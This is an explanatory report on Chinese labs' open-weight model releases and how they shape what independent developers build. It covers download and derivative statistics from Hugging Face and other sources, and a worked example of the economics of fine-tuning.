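# Open-weight releases from Chinese AI labs and the incentives of independent model developers

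## What is an open-weight release, and who are the independent developers who use it?

A large language model produces text by predicting it piece by piece. It stores what it has learned in its weights, which are billions or trillions of numbers that its makers adjust during training. In an open-weight release, the makers publish the weights so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machine and change it. With an API-only model, the owner keeps the weights and answers requests over the internet, as OpenAI and Anthropic do with their strongest models.

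Since 2025, Chinese companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai have published many of the strongest open-weight models. Independent developers are hobbyists, small teams and non-profits outside the large labs. They retrain these models for new languages and tasks, shrink them to fit on home computers and write the software that runs them. A few still train their own models.

### From training to download

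The Hangzhou startup DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4 on 24 April 2026 in two sizes, Pro and Flash, after training it in the usual stages. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a pretraining corpus of more than 32 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) drawn from web pages, code, mathematics and long documents. During pretraining, the most expensive stage, the model repeatedly predicts the next token, and each error shifts the weights slightly. The result is a base model, which continues a text fluently but has had little training in answering questions or following instructions.

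In post-training, DeepSeek made several specialist models from the base model, for fields such as mathematics, coding and instruction following. Each specialist learned first from good example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then from scores on its own attempts (reinforcement learning). DeepSeek then trained a single model to match the specialists' behaviour, a step known as distillation.

DeepSeek then uploaded four sets of weights to Hugging Face, a base version and a post-trained version of each size. Hugging Face runs the main website for publishing and downloading models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) counted 1.86 million models there. Alibaba also posts its releases on ModelScope, a similar Chinese site. Some weeks after the release, DeepSeek's collection page showed 2.97 million downloads for the post-trained Pro model and 11,400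 for its base version. These counts include automated fetches, so the ratio is rough, but most users clearly want the post-trained version.

An open-weight release arrives as a folder of files. *DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision Exp*, the hosting company FriendliAI's copy of the documentation for one V4 variant, lists an index to the weight files, a configuration file, the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens, code that formats conversations for the model, and a minimal program for running it. The MIT licence lets the recipient use, alter and resell all of it, provided the copyright notice stays attached.

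The release does not include the training data. In its model card, the document that accompanies a release, DeepSeek (2026) describes the data only in general terms. Pretraining used public information from the internet and data licensed from third parties, and the later stage used question-and-answer pairs produced by its research team, a small portion of which may be based on user input. The recipient can therefore run and modify the model, but cannot rebuild it or check what went into it. A fully open model, such as OLMo from the American non-profit Ai2, also comes with its data and training code. In *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), an Ai2 developer describes outside research on "glitch tokens", odd strings that make models fail in repeatable ways. The researchers traced part of the problem to tokens that were too rare in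 training, which is much easier to confirm when the corpus is public. Ai2 used the finding to improve its own models.

People disagree about whether an open-weight model is "open source". People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) uses the term but concedes that in AI it mostly means open weights. Members of r/LocalLLaMA, a large Reddit forum for people who run models at home, have argued about this for years. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) found purists there who insist on data and code, and pragmatists who care about what a release lets them do. One pragmatist called the source of a language model "economically useless" because hardly anyone could afford to retrain from it, which is true for most independent developers.

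### Adapters, quantised copies, merges and mixtures

Weights are useful to people with little money because changing a model costs far less than making one. The usual shortcut is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model's weights are arranged in large tables, or matrices. Instead of altering a matrix W, the developer freezes it and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

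W′ = W + BA

If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With B and A only 16 numbers wide, they hold 131,072 between them, less than one per cent as many. The developer publishes just these small matrices, a LoRA adapter, and anyone with the same base model can load it. In the blog post *Fine tuning small language models on a basic desktop PC* (2025), a hobbyist with no usable graphics card taught a half-billion-parameter model to answer in a fixed format. It took 50 examples and about ten minutes. (Parameters are, for practical purposes, the weights.)

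That changes a model's style, but adapters have limits when the aim is to improve general ability. *The cost of cutting-edge*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, describes a contest in which teams had one graphics processor and 24 hours to improve an open model. All the top teams used LoRA. The best scored about 68 to 70 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, when Google was reporting 90 per cent for its much larger Gemini Ultra.

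Memory is the other obstacle, and the arithmetic is short. Take a model with 27 billion parameters, the size of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. At 16-bit precision each parameter occupies two bytes:

27 billion × 2 bytes = 54 GB

At 4-bit precision each occupies half a byte:

27 billion × 0.5 bytes = 13.5 GB

Running the model also takes a few gigabytes of memory for the text being processed, so the 16-bit copy is too big for any gaming graphics card, while the 4-bit copy fits on a good one. A copy at reduced precision is called a quantised version. Rounding loses information, though often not much. According to its model card, Unsloth's *Qwen3.8-27B-FP8*, an 8-bit copy, performs almost identically to the original. QLoRA combines quantisation with adapters by training an adapter on top of a 4-bit model.

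A merge combines the weights of two or more related models, for instance by averaging them, and needs no training. Fine-tunes, adapters, quantised versions and merges are all derivatives, and derivatives can have derivatives of their own. Laufer and colleagues mapped the family tree of one IBM model, Granite 3.1, and found 146 descendants over five generations. Thirteen of its eighteen direct children were quantised copies, and only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had descendants of their own.

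Many recent flagship models are harder to run at home because they use a mixture-of-experts design. Each layer of DeepSeek-V4-Flash contains 256 blocks of weights called "experts". For each token, the model uses six of them, plus one additional expert that is always active. Flash uses only 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters at a time, so it does less arithmetic per token than a dense 27-billion-parameter model, which uses all its weights every time. But it still has to keep all 284 billion parameters available, which takes 142 GB at 4 bits each. This suits companies with big servers and thousands of customers much better than it suits hobbyists.

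Salvatore Sanfilippo, a programmer known online as antirez, nevertheless compressed Flash into files of 80 to 91 GB, or roughly two and a half bits per parameter, and wrote his own program to run them. In *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, a mirror of his files for users in mainland China, 42ailab warns that output quality is lower than the official version's and that only a few high-end machines can run them. Labs also publish models sized for home use. Alibaba Cloud says its dense Qwen3.6-27B is better at coding than its earlier flagship, which has 397 billion parameters.

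### Who the independent developers are

What people make from a release matters more for their incentives than whether they are amateurs, and by that measure there are three groups.

Most independent developers adapt released models. In a typical case from r/LocalLLaMA, one member published a fine-tune called WizardVicunaLM along with its training method, but lacked the means to try it at larger sizes. Others donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and shared quantised copies. More organised groups adapt models for neglected languages. The SpeakLeash Foundation, for example, built its Polish models on weights from the French company Mistral. Adapting a model still takes work. *When Models Meet Users* (2026), a study of discussions on Hugging Face, found that about a fifth of the threads on fine-tuning came from people stuck on the process itself, and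 that discussion centred on small models.

A much smaller group trains models from scratch, on budgets that differ by several orders of magnitude. AI-Radar's *Come addestrare un LLM da 500M parametri con 800 dollari* describes HobbyLM, a 500-million-parameter model that cost $800 to train. At the other end, the BigScience Workshop built BLOOM with more than 1,000 volunteers and time on a French public supercomputer. The German-led OpenGPT-X project used 800,000 processor-hours of public computing to train Teuken-7B, a mid-sized model for the European Union's 24 official languages. Teuken-7B still has less than a two-hundredth as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

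Other developers write tools that outlast any particular model. One is llama.cpp, which runs quantised models on ordinary computers. An experienced forum member started its offshoot, KoboldCpp, because updates to llama.cpp kept breaking things. The non-profit EleutherAI maintains a widely used test suite, the LM Evaluation Harness. Many developers belong to more than one group. Sanfilippo both quantises models and writes tools, and EleutherAI has also trained models from scratch.

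### Why they do it

The evidence on motives is self-reported. Lee and colleagues read 134 forum posts with 2,270 comments. Their sample ends in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released its R1 model, so it mostly describes the years before Chinese models became dominant. Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 projects, several of them inside large companies. Together the studies show the range of motives, but not how common each one is.

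Some people want a model for their own use. One forum member needed to keep therapy patients' data off other companies' servers. An unannounced update to an online service had broken another member's work. Cost can be a reason for or against running a model at home. One member who processed eight billion tokens at home paid $20 for electricity, while the cheapest online service would have charged $400. Another estimated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years to pay for itself. Others want to learn, and failed experiments cost them almost nothing once they have paid for the hardware.

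Reputation matters more to developers who publish their work. A developer at SCB 10X, the Thai company behind the Typhoon models, said that nobody talks about a model that stays private. Academics get citations from open work. Reputation sometimes leads to income, and forum members sell custom fine-tunes and private installations to businesses.

Independent developers want control over their models partly for practical reasons and partly on principle. The essay *Small personalized language models as a meaningful step* argues for moving everyday AI use to local open-weight models, partly because providers keep retiring versions that people depend on. Many forum members want to decide for themselves what a model may write, including fiction that commercial services refuse. AI Singapore, a national programme that builds models for Southeast Asian languages, regards its work as public infrastructure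 that no single company or country should own.

How developers react to a good free model depends on which of these motives they have. Someone who wants a private assistant will welcome it, but someone who hoped to be known for the best small model in Polish may not.

### From Llama and Mistral to Qwen and DeepSeek

In 2023 and 2024, independent developers usually started from Llama, made by the American company Meta, or from Mistral's models. r/LocalLLaMA is named after the first Llama. Many Chinese labs also first built on Llama and its architecture, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). Meta's licence required an application, and an engineer at the Chinese firm Ant Group told Linåker and colleagues that he could not apply from mainland China.

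The change came in January 2025 with DeepSeek's R1, a model trained to work through problems step by step and released under the MIT licence, which let anyone use it. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the “DeepSeek Moment”* (2026) argues that many teams no longer had to train large models from scratch to get strong reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen family, which comes in many sizes, became the common choice for fine-tuning. AI Singapore, which had used Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 2 for earlier work, released a Qwen-based model in late 2025. South Korean developers moved the same way. The share of their new models built on Chinese ones rose from 1.2 per cent in 2023 to 49.3 per cent in the first eight months of 2026, according to Ma's *Chinese AI models underpin nearly half of S.Korean developers' new releases* (2026). Switching is easy, and Linåker and colleagues cite earlier research that found developers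 "nomadic", gathering around each new model and then leaving for the next.

The main Chinese labs are these:

- Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, makes Qwen. In December 2026 it released Qwen4-35B-A3B for local use, as reported in TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026), weeks after keeping the larger Qwen4-Max closed, which Stan (2026) covered in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.
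- DeepSeek makes the V and R series.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes Kimi. Its Kimi K3, of July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).
- Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, makes the GLM models.
- MiniMax is another of the labs whose models Zhang (2026), in *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*, lists as spreading quickly abroad.
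- Baidu, the search company, kept its models closed until 2025 and then began releasing some of its flagships.

People who build on these releases have some reason to be grateful for them. A member of r/LocalLLaMA wrote that without Llama "we wouldn't have half as many interesting" projects, and the same reasoning applies to Qwen. But another member doubted that a garage or a small university lab could still make a good model, and each stronger free release raises the standard that such a lab has to meet. A strong free model could therefore add to the reasons for independent work or remove them.

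## How much independent work now rests on Chinese models?

By February 2026, about 70 per cent of new derivatives of well-known language models on Hugging Face started from a Chinese model, almost always one from Alibaba's Qwen family. China's lead in downloads is smaller and varies greatly with the counting method. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Hugging Face's file records and the labels uploaders attach to their files. It shows which models were downloaded and adapted, but does not distinguish hobbyists from companies, or people from automated programs.

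### Downloads by country

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) gives the fullest count of language models. Lambert and Brand's project campaigns for more investment in open models, especially American ones, so a Chinese lead helps their case, but they publish their list of models and describe their method in detail. They chose about 1,500 text-generating models released since ChatGPT, leaving out image generators and embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search and sorting. They assigned each model to the country where its developer has its headquarters. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, American models 723 million and European models 163 million. A year earlier, American models had led with 177 million downloads to China's 97 million. The Chinese total passed the American one in late July 2025.

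A download here means any request to Hugging Face's file servers, whether by a person or an automated script. Up to 10 July 2025, Lambert and Brand used figures that Hugging Face had supplied for six large developers, and filtered out sudden spikes. From August they added totals from their own daily scrape, without a filter. This change came within weeks of China taking the lead. Unfiltered data contain more noise, so some of the later growth is probably spurious for every country. Noise is unlikely to explain a gap of 428 million downloads, so the ranking is more reliable than the growth rates.

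Records from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, show the same trend in tokens processed rather than downloads. Among open models, the Chinese share of tokens rose from 2.8 per cent to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. But Lambert and Brand had data for only the ten most popular open models each month. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) decided against using OpenRouter in *Economies of Open Intelligence* because, in their view, it has a limited set of users and favours models that have no online service elsewhere. Their caution looks right, since one model from the phone maker Xiaomi went from nothing to 27.2 per cent of tokens within about a month of its release.

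Longpre's team, which includes several Hugging Face staff, used the company's internal logs and filtered them much more strictly. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 downloads, which left 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads between June 2020 and August 2025. For most of their results, they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old, because old models accumulate automated downloads. For example, an automated test for vLLM, a popular program for running models, repeatedly downloads OPT-125M, a small, outdated model that hardly anyone uses.

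Under these rules, China's share was only 17.1 per cent. Hugging Face (2026) put it at 41 per cent in its Spring report of 17 March. daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the period this covers and the corresponding American figure.

| Count | Models | Period | Chinese share | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models | November 2023 to March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
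| Hugging Face | Models on its site | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
| Longpre and colleagues | All kinds of model, less than a year old | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |

The last two rows differ mostly because they use different denominators. Longpre and colleagues attribute 33.8 per cent of downloads to individual users and 23.8 per cent to international online groups, neither of which has a country, leaving about 42 per cent for everyone else. China's 17.1 per cent is 40 per cent of that remainder, and America's 15.8 per cent is 37 per cent, close to Hugging Face's figures. Hugging Face gives no method for its 41 per cent, but it must have left these uploaders out or assigned them to countries. Elsewhere in the same report it attributes about half of all-time downloads to individuals and groups with no clear location, and the two national shares are too large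 to leave room for that half. Lambert and Brand's 56 per cent is higher because they count only language models, where Chinese labs are strongest, and because their data include seven more months of Qwen's growth.

### Mostly Qwen, and mostly small

Downloads of Chinese models are concentrated in Qwen, which accounts for 942 million of the 1.15 billion in *The ATOM Report*. DeepSeek had 128 million by January 2026. Uptake of models from Z.ai, MiniMax and Moonshot AI is "actually quite limited", according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, despite the attention their releases get. In February 2026, six Qwen3 models with 8 billion parameters or fewer drew 32.9 million downloads, about as many as all models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Mistral, Moonshot AI, Nvidia and OpenAI combined.

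Raw totals favour small models, which are cheap to run and which test software fetches constantly. Lambert and Brand therefore also compare each model with others of its own size, using what they call the Relative Adoption Metric:

RAM = D / C₁₀

D is a model's download count a given number of days after release. C₁₀ is the tenth-highest count among leading models of the same size class at the same age. A score of 1 means the model is keeping pace with the tenth most popular model in its class.

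This measure gives a less one-sided picture. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in 2025, scored about 20 after six months. Z.ai's GLM-5 also reached 20 after a month, but neither its predecessor, GLM-4.7, nor DeepSeek-V3.2 ever reached 1. Among models with 100 to 250 billion parameters, gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, compared with 4.4 million for the most popular Qwen model. DeepSeek leads among models with more than 250 billion. Dependence on Qwen is heaviest among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which independent developers can most easily run and retrain.

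### What people adapt

Derivatives are better evidence than downloads of what independent developers build on, since someone had to make each one. Developers who upload a derivative to Hugging Face can name its parent model in a label. Lambert and Brand counted derivatives with more than five downloads whose label named a model on their list, excluding copies that were only converted to run on a home computer. The remaining derivatives are mostly fine-tunes and adapters.

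In November 2023, 10 per cent of new derivatives were based on Chinese models. By February 2026 the share was 70 per cent, while the European share had fallen to 4 per cent from a peak of 58 per cent that was due to Mistral. Qwen alone had 69 per cent that month, so all the other Chinese labs together had about 1 per cent. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 the same month, which may have temporarily raised the figure. Lambert and Brand put Qwen's steady share since May 2025 at 40 per cent or more. The label data also have flaws. The filter missed a burst of spam uploads in June 2024, which made Qwen look dominant several months early.

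Hugging Face uses a broader count that includes conversions. On 14 August 2026 Hugging Face (2026) announced *State of Open Models: Summer 2026 Observations*, which put Qwen's derivatives at 151,448. In a passage reproduced by Constellation Research, the company says this is 2.6 times the total for all of Meta's models, and that Google's models have 82,506. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day in the first seven months of the year, in quiet months as well as after big launches. The autumn edition, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Reynolds, 2026), came out on 30 November. By then the total had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), which is about what that daily rate would produce.

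Large American companies also build on Chinese models. In the first seven months of 2026, most American open models above 100 billion parameters were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese account of the summer report. Developers had fine-tuned them, quantised them, converted their format or fitted them to particular chips. The few original models included Nvidia's Nemotron 3 series and Inkling, from the American startup Thinking Machines Lab. If firms of this size would rather adapt a large Chinese model than train one, it is no surprise that hobbyists do too. Permissive licences make this easy. Of 178 Chinese models above 20 billion parameters in the summer report, 59 per cent carried the Apache 2.0 licence and 22 per cent the MIT licence, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026).

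However, a count of derivatives mostly measures how many models people publish, not how much they are used. Hugging Face had 2.96 million public models in August 2026, and 85.6 per cent of them had fewer than 200 all-time downloads. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a machine-drafted summary of the summer report, 1.5 per cent of the models accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads. The typical fine-tune therefore has almost no audience beyond its maker, which is discouraging for anyone who publishes to build a reputation.

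Hugging Face's figure for download concentration also needs correcting. It wrote in spring that the 200 most popular models, or 0.01 per cent of the total, account for 49.6 per cent of downloads. Longpre and colleagues give the same share for a larger group, the 2,875 models that ranked in the top 200 in at least one week over five years. Theirs is probably the original figure, which Hugging Face seems to have summarised wrongly. Counts of little-used models also differ between studies. Longpre's team found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in August 2025, whereas the summer report implies only about 430,000 a year later. Lifetime downloads cannot fall, so the two must define a download or a model differently.

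### Independent developers' share, and the repackagers

Longpre and colleagues also sorted downloads by the type of account that published the model. Companies' share fell from about 70 per cent before 2022 to 37 per cent in 2025, while the share of users unaffiliated with any organisation rose from 17 to 39 per cent. Hugging Face cited these figures in its spring report as evidence that independent developers now account for much of the ecosystem.

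The free Chinese models do not explain the growth in unaffiliated users' share of downloads. That share was 16.5 per cent up to 2022, 34.0 per cent in 2023, 39.6 per cent in 2024 and 38.7 per cent in 2025. The jump came two years before DeepSeek's R1, and the share stopped growing when the strong Chinese language models arrived. Longpre and colleagues connect the jump with Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose weights came out in 2022, and with the thousands of hobbyists who made small adapters for particular artistic styles. Online community groups did gain share, from 3.8 per cent in 2024 to 9.6 per cent in 2025.

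Many of these groups repackage other people's models. Longpre and colleagues call them intermediaries, and found that three of them accounted for over 22 per cent of downloads of models less than a year old:

- lmstudio-community publishes quantised copies for LM Studio, a desktop program for running models at home.
- comfy repackages image and video models for ComfyUI, a tool popular with digital artists. One of its most popular uploads is a version of Wan 2.1, Alibaba's video model.
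- mlx-community converts models to MLX, Apple's software for running them on Mac computers.

Unsloth does similar work and is the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's summer figures, after Qwen and Google. It publishes quantised versions of models and copies ready for fine-tuning, many of them based on Qwen. The labs leave nearly all of this work to others. Qwen's own team published 54 of the 28,531 conversions of Qwen models to GGUF, the file format that llama.cpp reads.

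For this reason the 39 per cent is a poor measure of independent model-making. Downloading a 4-bit Qwen from a hobbyist's account adds to the hobbyist's total, although Alibaba trained the model. *Open Weights, Counted* (2026), published by The Stochastic Parrot, a site that AI models write and run, gives a rough idea of how much this matters. It traces each language model on Hugging Face back through its parent labels and credits its downloads to the original developer. Counted this way, Qwen had 51 per cent of language-model downloads in September 2026, up from 29 per cent a year earlier, and 38 per cent of Qwen's downloads were of copies on other people's accounts. That share was 70 per cent for Mistral and 8 per cent for OpenAI.

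The repackagers still matter to users because they choose which models to convert and how soon, and most home users can't run a model until someone quantises it. But what the repackagers publish depends almost entirely on what the labs release.

### Which models scientists use

Scientific papers provide a check that does not depend on Hugging Face. Dunivin (2026), in *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, searched 21 million full-text articles for the names of language models and found some in about 340,000. Many of these names meant something else, such as "Solar" for the sun or "llama" for the animal. Dunivin trained one classifier to identify from the surrounding words which names referred to language models, and another to judge whether the researchers had used the model or only mentioned it. A third removed statements that ChatGPT had helped with the writing. This filtering left 157,446 papers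 from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin checked a DeepSeek model's labels against 150 hand-labelled passages, then used the model to label the training examples. The classifier for use agreed with the labels 89 per cent of the time.

Dunivin then separated papers that used one model family from papers that used several. Those that used several usually compare models, so including Qwen shows only that the authors thought it worth testing. In the first half of 2026, 62.1 per cent of them included Qwen, nearly as many as included OpenAI's GPT models. Single-family papers are better evidence of preference, because their authors chose one tool for the job. GPT's share of these papers fell from 80.9 per cent in 2023 to 44.2 per cent in 2026, while Qwen's rose to 22.0 per cent. Open-weight models of any origin reached 44.0 per cent. About three in five of those papers used Chinese models, or roughly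 27 per cent of all single-family papers.

A good part of this comes from inside China. After adjusting for date and field of research, Dunivin estimated that 37.1 per cent of single-family papers with a first or last author at a Chinese institution relied on a Chinese open-weight model in 2026, compared with 9.2 per cent of those with no visible link to China. The second estimate is probably somewhat low, because data on authors' countries are often missing, especially for Qwen papers. Only 39.5 per cent of the single-family Qwen papers from 2026 had a country on record.

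Even if the true figure were double, scientists outside China would depend on Chinese models much less than the derivative counts suggest. These scientists also depend on Chinese models less than the South Korean developers who built nearly half of their new models on them in 2026. The difference makes sense because a scientist who needs to sort documents can pay a few dollars for an online service, while someone who wants to publish a modified model needs the weights.

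### Why Alibaba's totals are higher than Hugging Face's

In August 2026 Alibaba announced that Qwen had passed 3 billion downloads and 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face had just published counts of 2.045 billion downloads and 151,448 derivatives. News coverage muddled the two sets of figures. Zhang, in the state-run Global Times, attributed the 3 billion figure to Hugging Face, although it came from an Alibaba email. TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model* presented the difference as exaggeration by Alibaba.

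For downloads that is probably unfair. Hugging Face counted only its own site and only 2026. CCPIT, reprinting China Daily, describes Alibaba's number as a cumulative total across all sites, including ModelScope. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reported instead that Qwen gathered the 3 billion "in the past six months", which would require about a billion downloads outside Hugging Face in half a year. The cumulative reading fits better with an earlier claim. In November 2025, in a text that the World Internet Conference (2025) published, Alibaba Cloud put Qwen's total at more than 600 million. Lambert and Brand recorded 87.5 million Qwen downloads in December. Adding Hugging Face's 2,045 million for 2026 gives:

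600 + 87.5 + 2,045 ≈ 2,730 million

That leaves about 270 million for ModelScope and other sites this year. The sum is rough because the three sources do not count exactly the same models, but it makes 3 billion believable.

The derivative figures are harder to reconcile, since both are lifetime totals. Some derivatives are on ModelScope, and Alibaba may also be using a looser definition. In spring, Hugging Face counted 113,000 models derived from the Qwen family, but more than 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. Applying the same ratio to August's 151,448 would give about 268,000, most of the way to Alibaba's figure. Neither Rai nor CCPIT reports how Alibaba counted derivatives. Alibaba's count has been well above Hugging Face's for some time. It claimed 170,000 derivatives in November 2025, and Hugging Face's count reached that level about a year later.

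The definition also matters within Hugging Face's data. Lambert and Brand leave out GGUF conversions, while Hugging Face includes them. If all 28,531 conversions are part of the Qwen total, they make up almost a fifth of it. Whether to count them depends on the question, because converting a file takes skill and helps thousands of people but does not make a new model.

Automated requests inflate download totals for small models. An embedding model called all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had 1.55 billion downloads in the first seven months of 2026, three-quarters as many as the whole Qwen family, but only 5,156 people had marked it as a favourite. Other software loads it automatically and repeatedly, and AI coding agents have now begun to fetch models too. Qwen's most popular models are also small, so automated requests surely account for some of its lead over DeepSeek.

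For large models, by contrast, download counts understate use. A company can download DeepSeek-V4-Pro once, copy it to its own servers and serve thousands of employees, and this counts as one download. Cloud providers also keep their own copies, and people who use a model through an online service do not appear in the count at all. Lambert and Brand argue that the trends hold up because other records of use correlate strongly with downloads. That is reasonable for ranking countries and model families, but it does not give a number of users. No one has published a figure for how many of the downloads come from independent developers.

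### What the same people would otherwise have built

Even if all these counts were perfect, they would show only which models developers used, and the effect on developers' incentives depends on what they would have done without those models. A person who fine-tunes Qwen might otherwise have fine-tuned Google's Gemma, paid for an online service, trained a small model from scratch or done something unrelated. The Chinese release has replaced an independent model only if that person would have trained one from scratch.

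The data give some hints about the first two. Calculated from The Stochastic Parrot's shares, Qwen's monthly downloads rose from roughly 90 million to 450 million in the year to September 2026, while those of Meta's models fell from 50.7 million to 40.8 million. Downloads that Llama lost can therefore explain very little of Qwen's growth. But many of the new downloaders, human or automated, might have chosen Llama or Gemma if Qwen had not existed, and the figures don't capture that kind of diversion.

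Among the papers in Dunivin's study that used a single model family, GPT's share fell by about 37 percentage points while Qwen's rose by 22. This suggests that many researchers who now run Qwen would otherwise have used OpenAI's service. That inference is uncertain, because different people wrote the papers in different years, and Dunivin says the study cannot identify motives or separate the effects of price, performance, language and access.

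The effect on training from scratch is the hardest to measure, because a model that someone decided not to train has no Hugging Face page or downloads. If a small team drops its plan to pretrain a model for its own language and fine-tunes Qwen instead, its model is counted as one more Qwen derivative, the same as a model from a beginner who would never have pretrained one.

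## How does a strong free model change what is worth building?

Model counts leave out models that were never built, so the effect of free weights on developers' decisions has to be partly reasoned out. When Alibaba or DeepSeek releases a strong model, an independent developer can adapt it, train one from scratch, or use the release as it is. A better release affects the value of each option differently.

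### What each choice is worth

Let q be what a developer's model is worth to one user per week, and f what the best free alternative is worth to the same user. The value of building is then roughly:

value = (q − f) × N × T + R − C

N is the number of users, and T is the number of weeks before a free model catches up. R is the private rewards, such as learning, enjoyment and reputation, and C is the money and time the developer spends. If q is below f, the first term is zero because users will choose the free model. Doing neither is worth zero, since the developer gets f anyway.

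When developers train from scratch, their model's quality q depends on their own data and computing power, so each improvement in the free model's quality f reduces their lead. Once f passes q, their model has no practical value, however many people it was meant for. These developers also face the highest costs. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) connects these costs with scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more data, parameters and computing power. The expense limits how many organisations can contribute new pretrained models, while a much more varied group contributes datasets, training methods and fine-tunes. Training from scratch for practical use remains valuable mainly where f is low, for example in a language that the big labs neglect.

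A strong free model does not reduce what developers learn by training their own. Someone who builds a tiny model to understand how pretraining works learns the same lesson whatever Alibaba releases, and a good free model may even make it easier by helping to write the training code. Reputation is a harder case, because a developer can earn respect for a clever method, but a model that nobody needs will get less notice.

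For a developer who adapts the free model, q is f plus whatever the adaptation adds, so a better base gives a better result for the same work. But their lead over others is only what they added, and it lasts until the next release makes that addition unnecessary.

### A $200 fine-tune

In this invented example, a developer has 100 tasks a week, such as turning scanned invoices into database entries, and saves $1 for each one the model gets right. The free base model gets 60 per cent right. A $200 fine-tune raises that to 75 per cent, which saves another $15 a week.

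The next free base model reaches 72 per cent without tuning. The old fine-tune still leads it, but by only 3 points, or $3 a week. If the release after that passes 75 per cent, the lead disappears.

| | New base every six weeks | New base every six months |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over the 60% base | $90 | $390 |
| Gain over the 72% base | $18 | $78 |
| Cost of the fine-tune | $200 | $200 |
| Net result | −$92 | +$268 |

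The same work on the same task loses money in one case and more than doubles the developer's money in the other. Counting only the first base model, the fine-tune needs a little over 13 weeks to pay for itself. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and Qwen4-35B-A3B in December, with at least two generations in between, or about one every three months. At that pace this developer would roughly break even, although the numbers in this example are invented and others would give a different answer. At about 185 tasks a week, the fine-tune would also break even on the six-week schedule.

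The $200 covers only computing. A developer who also spends 20 hours on the work and values each hour at $50 has a total cost of $1,200 and loses money on either schedule. A hobbyist who enjoys those 20 hours can reasonably count them as a reward.

When the 72 per cent base arrives, the developer has to decide whether to tune again. The first fine-tune removed 15 of every 40 failures, and a second that removed the same proportion would take the new base from 72 to 82.5 per cent. But the developer's existing model already succeeds 75 per cent of the time, so the second fine-tune would add only $7.50 a week and need almost 27 weeks to recover another $200. Skipping a generation would often make sense. If the developer can reuse the training examples and scripts, and a repeat costs $40, it pays for itself in just over five weeks. The examples are therefore a better investment than the fine-tuned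 weights, because they still work on the next base.

Faster releases give developers less reason to fine-tune, but they don't leave them worse off. Over 26 weeks, a developer who never fine-tunes and gets the 72 per cent base model after six weeks saves $1,800. One who fine-tunes and then waits six months for a new base model saves $1,750 after costs. Any loss falls on people who wanted to make the improvement themselves and on users whose needs the labs don't serve.

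### Giving a fine-tune away

In the six-week case, the maker spends $200 on the fine-tune and saves $108. Ten people with the same workload would save $1,080 between them by using it, so it is worth making for the group, but any one of them would lose money making it alone.

Economists asked a similar question around 2000 about Linux and the Apache web server, which programmers were writing without pay. They explained that programmers did this partly to fix problems they had themselves and partly to show their talent to other programmers, employers and investors. Public work signals talent best when the right people can see it, when effort clearly changes the result, and when the result reveals something about the person who produced it.

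Fine-tunes are a weaker signal of a developer's skill than code. Choksi, Mandel and Benthall (2025), in *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models*, point out that people can attribute and debate lines of code, while weights hide the individual choices that produced them. A stronger base model probably weakens the signal further, because more of the final quality is the lab's work. The same economists noticed that programmers join projects with interesting problems left to solve, and that Apache's founders were partly responding to the lack of a good commercial alternative. A strong free model removes some of those problems, at least for general use.

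Downloadable model weights are a public good, meaning that many people can use them at once and nobody can easily be kept from using them. The standard account of how one large gift to a public good affects other people's giving is *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986). In it, each person decides how much to give after taking everyone else's contributions into account. Other people's gifts work like extra income, so each person gives less and spends some of the benefit on themselves.

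Suppose a developer has $100 and always wants half of the available money, hers plus anything others contribute, to go to a shared model. If no one else contributes, she gives $50. If a company contributes $40, the available money is $140, so she wants $70 in the shared model and gives only $30, a reduction economists call crowding out. The total rises by $20 instead of $40. If the company contributes $100 or more, she gives nothing.

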